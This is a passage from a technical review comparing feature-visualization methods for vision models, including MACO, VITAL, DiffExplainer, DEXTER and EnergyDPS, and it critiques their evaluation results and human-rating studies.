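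### From one photograph to the whole unit

An edit tests which parts of one photograph affect the unit's activation. For the unit that responds to buses and cats, removing the bus from a top exemplar will lower the activation every time, and the researcher may never think to test cats. More edits to the same exemplars would strengthen the evidence about buses, but the explanation would still leave out cats. The researcher also needs to edit photographs that activate the unit moderately, because those include the cats.

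The activation that remains after an edit can also help identify what drives the unit. Suppose removing a bird lowers the activation from 8 to 3, but similar photographs without birds usually have an activation of 0. The remaining activation may come from something else in the picture, a trace of the bird such as its shadow, or something the generator put in the bird's place. Removing the bird with a second generator would help distinguish these explanations, because two generators are less likely to leave the same trace.

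Generators also limit which hypotheses researchers can test. Augustin and colleagues warn that their method may miss content that Stable Diffusion can't draw, and Zaigrajew and colleagues expect similar problems with medical and satellite images. Ji and colleagues found some evidence of this with a network trained on satellite images. The generated pictures looked very different from the real ones, and CLIP-Dissect's average activation rate was 43 per cent, compared with 57 per cent on the same type of network trained on photographs of places. Worse descriptions may explain some of the difference, but a correct description would also score badly if the generator couldn't draw its subject from above.

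## Direct comparisons of methods meant to be readable and faithful

Gradient ascent needs some restriction to produce readable pictures. Recent methods hold the amount of fine detail constant, copy the way photographs activate the network, search for a text prompt, or steer an image generator with the unit's gradient. Their developers usually report better pictures. It is less certain that the pictures explain units better, because most tests measure how the pictures look, not what people can predict after seeing them.

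### Fixing the detail or copying photographs

*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* introduced a method called MACO, which treats an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. As *VITAL* describes the method, MACO takes the magnitudes $r$ from a typical image and adjusts only the phases $\varphi$:

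$$\varphi^*=\arg\max_{\varphi}\;a\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\big)$$

The inverse Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds the waves together to give an image. Fine detail comes from high-frequency waves, so the image can't contain more of it than a typical image does. But MACO leaves the phases free, and they determine where edges and shapes appear. An image with natural magnitudes and random phases looks like clouds, so natural magnitudes alone don't produce a picture of an object. In the comparisons in *VITAL*, MACO's images of classes are full of repeated patterns.

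VITAL adjusts a synthesised image until the network's earlier layers respond to it as they do to reference photographs. It does not maximise the unit's activation. For a class output, the references are random photographs of the class. For a hidden unit, they are crops of photographs that activate it strongly.

For each channel, VITAL sorts the $n$ values in the activation map and compares them with the sorted values from the references:

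$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(z_{(k)}-z^{\mathrm{ref}}_{(k)}\right)^2$$

Suppose a channel has the values 9, 8, 7 and 1 at four positions in the synthesised image, and the references have 5, 1, 1 and 0. Reducing $L$ pulls the 9 towards 5 and the 8 and 7 towards 1. The pattern the channel detects can then appear once but not three times. Sorting discards the positions, so this comparison does not make the parts of an object appear in the right arrangement. The researchers acknowledge that VITAL, like the other methods they tried, has difficulty with complex arrangements.

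A reference photograph also activates channels that have nothing to do with the unit. For example, many of the references for a unit that responds to beaks may also contain grass. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit, using layer-wise relevance propagation. The grass should then have little influence if the estimate is right.

VITAL takes its references for hidden units from the top of the ranking, so its images summarise the top exemplars. They can be easier to take in than nine separate photographs, but they have the same limits.

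### VITAL's own tests

The researchers made images for ImageNet classes and checked whether the network being explained and a separate CLIP model each recognised the right class. The comparison included DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses feature statistics but doesn't work on vision transformers.

| Network | Images | Recognised by the network | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
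| ResNet50 | VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| ResNet50 | DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| ResNet50 | MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| ResNet50 | Photographs | – | 69.1% |
| ViT-L-32 | VITAL | 89.6% | 56.0% |
| ViT-L-32 | MACO | 24.9% | 17.5% |
| ViT-L-32 | Photographs | – | 65.8% |

MACO's low score with the network itself is surprising, since MACO maximises the class output directly. But an image that produces a high output for one class can produce an even higher output for another, and the researchers found that irrelevant content in MACO's images often led the network to predict an unrelated class.

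The results with CLIP are better evidence of readability, because VITAL did not use CLIP to make the images. But CLIP only measures whether a picture looks like a zebra, and VITAL began with photographs of zebras. A collage of those photographs would also score well, whatever the network had learned about zebras.

The researchers also used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the feature statistics of synthesised images and photographs; lower scores are better. VITAL scored far better than MACO on all five networks, but it optimises similar statistics, as the researchers acknowledge. Images can also match feature statistics closely and still be hard to recognise. On ResNet50, DeepInversion had an even better FID than VITAL (35.8 against 58.8), although CLIP recognised far fewer of its images.

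Fifty-eight people rated how well images fitted a class name, rated how well images for hidden units matched the units' reference photographs, and described images of classes in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. In the last task, a text model compared each description with the class name, which participants had not been shown. Even at the fifth percentile, the similarity was about 0.5 for VITAL's images, compared with about 0.25 for the other methods.

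The free descriptions are the most convincing result because participants had no label or photograph to guide them, but they covered only class outputs. The task with hidden units favoured VITAL because participants judged whether the images resembled the kind of photographs that VITAL copies. VITAL again did best in a second study, which used a simple multiple-choice task from earlier work.

### Searching for a prompt

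Prompt methods leave the drawing to a text-to-image generator. DiffExplainer replaces part of the prompt with vectors of numbers, called a soft prompt, and adjusts them by gradient ascent to maximise the average activation of the generated images:

$$c^*=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta(\cdot|c)}[s(x)]$$

Here $c$ is the prompt and $p_\theta(\cdot|c)$ is the distribution of images the generator produces from it. The prompt's vectors need not correspond to any words, so a person can look at the images but can't read the prompt.

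*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) requires the prompt to consist of real words. The language model BERT fills in the blanks in a sentence, and Stable Diffusion generates a picture from the completed sentence. DEXTER then uses the vision model's activation on the picture to adjust a set of vectors that influence which words BERT fills in next. After the search, a vision-language model captions the pictures and writes a report on what the classifier seems to rely on. The method does not require the training photographs.

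Choosing a word is a discrete choice, which normally blocks the gradient. DEXTER uses a standard approximation to get around this, but the gradient that reached the adjustable vectors was still too weak. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore gave BERT the extra task of predicting the words that have worked best so far. The search scores each word by its average result over all the attempts that used it, so that one lucky picture doesn't keep a bad word in use.

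The prompts were tested on 30 ImageNet classes. In 15 of these, the features of interest were spurious, like the background, and in the other 15 they were core features of the object. The measure was how many of 100 images generated for each class activated that class.

| Prompt | Spurious | Core |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1 | 86.4 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 |
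| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 |

For core features, DEXTER scored barely higher than the class name, so nearly all its advantage came from the spurious ones. This makes sense, since the prompt "dog sled" already names a sled but may not produce the background that a classifier has learned to rely on. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the spurious group had only 15 classes and scores varied greatly between them, with standard deviations of 31 points for DEXTER and 39 for the class name. The row for DiffExplainer is based on captions rather than its soft prompts, so it is weak evidence of how strongly DiffExplainer's own images activate the classifier.

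Carnemolla and colleagues also recruited 100 people to compare images from the two methods with heatmaps of the image regions the classifier used. People more often saw similar meaning or context in DEXTER's images, and similar shape, texture or colour in DiffExplainer's. They chose "none" less often for DEXTER. On CLIP-IQA, an automatic score of image quality, DEXTER averaged 0.94 and DiffExplainer 0.89. The difference in what people noticed suggests that words capture a scene well but lose some of its visual detail, which matters when a unit responds to a texture.

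### Steering the generator with the unit

EnergyDPS, from Zhou and colleagues, uses no prompts. It aims to sample images from the soft distribution in their KL framework, $q_\beta(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$, with a diffusion model in place of the natural image distribution $p$.

EnergyDPS changes each denoising step to favour images that activate the unit. Let $x_i$ be the noisy image at step $i$. The diffusion model provides $u_\theta(x_i,i)$, an estimate of the direction in which $x_i$ would become more probable, and from this EnergyDPS predicts the finished image:

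$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_i+(1-\bar\alpha_i)\,u_\theta(x_i,i)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}}$$

The known constant $\bar\alpha_i$ describes how much of the original image remains under the noise. EnergyDPS then runs the vision model on $\hat x_0$, because the vision model was trained on clean images and its activation on a noisy one would mean little. The ordinary denoising step would give some image $x'_{i-1}$, to which EnergyDPS adds a push from the unit:

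$$x_{i-1}=x'_{i-1}+\zeta_i\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_i}s(\hat x_0)$$

The constant $\zeta_i$ sets the size of the push at that step, and $\beta$ sets its overall strength. The gradient passes through both the vision model and the diffusion model, but neither needs further training, so the same procedure works for thousands of features.

The push is an approximation. A noisy image could turn into many different finished images, and exact sampling would use the gradient of $\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta s(x_0)}\,|\,x_i]$, which averages over all of them. EnergyDPS instead uses the activation on one predicted image, which is roughly their average. Suppose the noisy image is equally likely to become a bird with an activation of 8 or a car with an activation of 0. With $\beta=1$, the logarithm in the exact expression is about 7.3, but EnergyDPS measures the activation on a blend of the bird and the car, and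 that activation could be almost anything. Zhou and colleagues prove that the exact procedure samples from the right distribution, and they acknowledge that EnergyDPS gives up exactness for generality.

In the experiments on a real vision model, they also switched the push off whenever the activation exceeded a cap $c$. This prevents extreme activations but changes the target distribution. In the exact version of the procedure, a cap would replace $e^{\beta s(x)}$ with $e^{\beta\min(s(x),c)}$, which gives all images above the cap the same factor. As $\beta$ grows, that distribution approaches the natural one restricted to images with activations at or above $c$, which is the hard constraint that the framework was meant to improve on. The experiments therefore test a useful image generator, but they do not strictly test the advantage of soft constraints over hard ones.

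### A comparison at matched activation

Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with MACO and DiffExplainer on a convolutional version of DINOv3. They trained a transcoder on a middle layer, using a type of sparse autoencoder whose encoder also uses neighbouring positions. They then chose 100 of its high-activation features at random. They matched activations across the methods, using the top four ImageNet photographs as the target.

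They then applied two automatic quality scores that need no reference image. NRQM was developed to judge enlarged photographs, and QualiCLIP uses CLIP to judge quality. Higher scores are better for both.

| Method | Mean activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.423 | 4.49 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.326 | 6.75 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.579 | 6.78 |

EnergyDPS came first on both scores, but on NRQM it was practically tied with DiffExplainer. Zhou and colleagues describe its NRQM as comparable to MACO's and higher than DiffExplainer's. That fits one of the two features they report separately, but for the 100 features its NRQM was comparable to DiffExplainer's and higher than MACO's. In a later layer, its lead on QualiCLIP almost disappeared, at 0.428 against 0.427 for MACO, although it kept a large lead over MACO on NRQM.

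Neither score takes the feature into account. A sharp photograph of a teapot would score well as an explanation of a feature that responds to feathers, so the scores are useful only together with a check that the picture activates the feature. Even then, they measure picture quality, not whether a viewer can find the content that matters.

It is also unclear which method produced the MACO results. In their appendix, Zhou and colleagues expand the name as "Masked Augmentation-Consistency Optimization" and describe a procedure that starts from random values, changes the pixels directly for 1,000 steps and favours images that keep their effect under simple transformations. They don't mention fixing the magnitudes, which is the published method's defining step and the source of its name. If the description is accurate, their baseline is closer to the older method of Olah and colleagues. They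 may instead have run the published method and described it wrongly, which could be checked in the code they used.

Zhou and colleagues do not compare EnergyDPS with VITAL. They classify VITAL as activation maximisation, although it matches features instead of maximising activation, and MACO is the only method they test from that group. VITAL did better than MACO in VITAL's own studies, so beating MACO doesn't show that EnergyDPS is better than the best alternative that doesn't use a generator.

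### What the raters saw

Four people and two AI models rated the images for the same 100 features. For each feature and method, they saw a grid of four images without the method's name, wrote a short description of what the images had in common, and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4.

| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
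| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

Zhou and colleagues report mean human ratings of 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO. These figures match the averages for only the first three of the four raters. Averaging all four gives 2.88, 1.79 and 2.02, which puts MACO ahead of DiffExplainer.

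All six raters gave EnergyDPS the highest mean score, but the size of its lead over MACO depends mostly on Person 3, who gave nearly every MACO grid the lowest possible score. Without that person, the average lead among the human raters falls from 0.86 to 0.30. The raters may have understood the scale differently, because its lowest point covers both images with no visible shared concept and images that are too unclear. A rater who reads the scale as a measure of image quality will mark down anything that looks synthetic.

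The raters also agreed slightly more in their descriptions of EnergyDPS's images, as measured by a text model. But neither agreement nor a high rating shows that a description is correct, because raters can agree on content that the generator added. The raters did not predict how the feature would respond to a new photograph.

The study left out exemplars, so it can't show whether EnergyDPS's images are easier to understand than the top four photographs. There is some reason to doubt that they are, because in earlier experiments photographs helped people predict a unit's response more than the synthesised images of the time did. The comparison also doesn't show that photographs fail to activate the features. The photographs' activation was the target for the other methods, so by construction the photographs activated the features about as strongly as the other methods' images did.

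Zhou and colleagues also argue against retrieval because it is slow. Finding the top photographs took 4,252 seconds, compared with 96 for EnergyDPS, 48 for MACO and 217 for DiffExplainer. But one pass through ImageNet can record the activations of every feature at once, so a search covering 100 features would take about 43 seconds per feature.

EnergyDPS may be more useful for exploring lower activations. For one feature, images with low activations showed green surfaces and white lines like a tennis court's. As the activation rose, a tennis ball appeared consistently and the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the strongest images would describe a ball detector and miss the court. Photographs that activate the feature less strongly might reveal the same pattern, and would help check whether the generator added the courts just because they usually accompany tennis balls.

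### Features without a name

Zhou and colleagues argue that prompts can't express every feature. Let $Q$ be the set of image distributions that some prompt can produce and that reach the required mean activation, and let $q_\beta$ be the soft solution. Their theorem is

$$\min_{q\in Q}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}(q_\beta\,\|\,p_\theta)+\inf_{q\in Q}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta).$$

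The last term is the distance from the best solution to the nearest one that a prompt can produce. It is zero if some prompt produces exactly the right images, but it may be large if the feature responds to a curve that has no name. The theorem therefore shows how a limited vocabulary would worsen the result, but not how limited prompts are in practice, and Zhou and colleagues don't estimate the distance for any feature.

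In the experiment, DiffExplainer activated the features almost as strongly as the other methods. For a feature whose images suggested wings, it reached an activation of 16.5, compared with 15.8 for EnergyDPS. So its soft prompts were faithful in the narrow sense that they activated the unit. But its images were harder to read, and they often showed something different from the exemplars and from the other methods' images.

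The limited expressiveness of prompts may explain this, but the two methods also used different generators. DiffExplainer used Stable Diffusion 1.5, while EnergyDPS used a model trained on ImageNet, which also supplied the exemplars and the transcoder's training images. The theorem compares solutions under one generator, so it doesn't apply directly here. Zhou and colleagues consider the comparison conservative because they regard Stable Diffusion as the stronger generator, but the ImageNet model had the advantage of closely matching the exemplars.

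DEXTER failed more clearly. Its best image for the wing-like feature had an activation of only 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that real words restrict the search even more than soft prompts do. But this was one run on one feature, and since "wing" is a common word, the search may simply have failed to find it. DEXTER is known to be fragile in this way. When Carnemolla and colleagues removed the extra word-prediction task, the average number of images that activated the right class fell from 75 in 100 to 12. Measuring the feature's activation on pictures generated from the prompt "a wing" would help show whether the search failed or no suitable word exists.

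DEXTER has also produced plausible results for some hidden units. Carnemolla and colleagues applied it to the five most active features for "dog sled" in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, and its descriptions suggested that none of the five represented a sled. Units this close to the output may be easier to describe in words than those in a middle layer.

### The generator's share of the picture

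*VITAL* objects to using a learned generator mainly because the pictures also reflect the generator's biases. Zhou and colleagues tested how much the choice of generator matters by replacing their ImageNet generator with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces.

| Generator used by EnergyDPS | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 0.579 | 6.78 |
| Trained on faces | 0.479 | 6.74 |

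Zhou and colleagues conclude that a narrow generator can distort the explanation. Their results also suggest that image-quality scores can't detect a badly matched generator. A generator that has seen only faces is poorly suited to explaining 100 assorted features, yet its NRQM hardly changed and its QualiCLIP was still higher than MACO's or DiffExplainer's. They don't give the activations or human ratings for these images, which would have been more informative.

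An added objective can distort an explanation in a similar way. Suppose a researcher also rewards images for matching a caption or a class, with a score $f(x)$ that must average at least $r$. Zhou and colleagues define the distortion $\delta$ as the smallest divergence from $q_\beta$ of any distribution that meets this demand at the same mean activation, and prove that

$$\delta\;\ge\;\sup_{\eta\ge0}\left\{\eta r-\log\mathbb{E}_{q_\beta}\big[e^{\eta f(x)}\big]\right\}.$$

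The lower bound is above zero whenever $r$ is higher than the average of $f$ under $q_\beta$. If $f$ were normally distributed and $r$ were two standard deviations above that average, the bound would be 2 nats.

To demonstrate the effect, they steered EnergyDPS with both an SAE feature and a caption describing a great white shark. Across four images, the content changed greatly and the match with the caption rose from 4 to 41, while the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18. When they instead rewarded similarity to a reference image, the results came to resemble that image at about the same activation, so checking the activation would not have revealed the influence of either the caption or the reference image.

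The soft distribution adds the generator's log probability to $\beta s(x)$, just as it would add a caption score, so the generator also influences which of the many images with a given activation appear. This keeps the images close to natural ones but, as Zhou and colleagues concede, can hide unnatural content that the unit responds to.

Suppose a unit responds equally to brick walls and to a fine checkerboard pattern that almost never appears in photographs. If the generator assigns brick walls a million times the probability, EnergyDPS should produce them about a million times as often. The viewer would see a clear, natural picture of bricks, which the raters would probably score highly. But someone checking whether an outsider could manipulate the network would need to know about the checkerboard, which ascent without a generator is more likely to find. A noisy picture can therefore be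 worth keeping alongside a readable one.

Using several generators can also help, because content that appears with both a face generator and an ImageNet generator is more likely to come from the unit than content that appears with only one. This test can't reveal content that neither generator can draw.

### SAE features, neurons and diffusion models

Zhou and colleagues used EnergyDPS to compare 100 random SAE features with 100 random neurons. GPT-5.4 rated four images for each unit, and units scoring above 2.5 counted as interpretable. By this standard, 74 per cent of the SAE features and 28 per cent of the neurons were interpretable. The mean rating was 2.90 for the features and 2.24 for the neurons.

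The difference is large, but only one AI model did the rating, and the rating measures how much the four images have in common. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, a good sampler should draw some of each, and the grid should get a low score even though it accurately shows a polysemantic neuron. Experiments by Colin and colleagues, in which people predicted responses to photographs, found a smaller advantage for learned directions over neurons, of four to nine percentage points.

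Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, made a similar comparison inside a diffusion model, where the units to explain belong to the generator itself. They used gradient ascent to find inputs that strongly activate single channels or SAE features in one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The images for one SAE feature showed diagonal strokes from the top left to the bottom right. Its dataset examples shared that composition but no object, so the synthesised images made the pattern easier to see. The images for one channel mixed eyes, noses, paws and fur, and were hard to interpret even though they raised its activation to 14.3, well above its normal range of 3 to 5. The method depended on a starting image made by amplifying the feature inside the generator. Without one, every result in the tuning tests collapsed into noise. The evidence comes from one model and one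 layer, and the researchers judged the images by eye, without human participants or a score.
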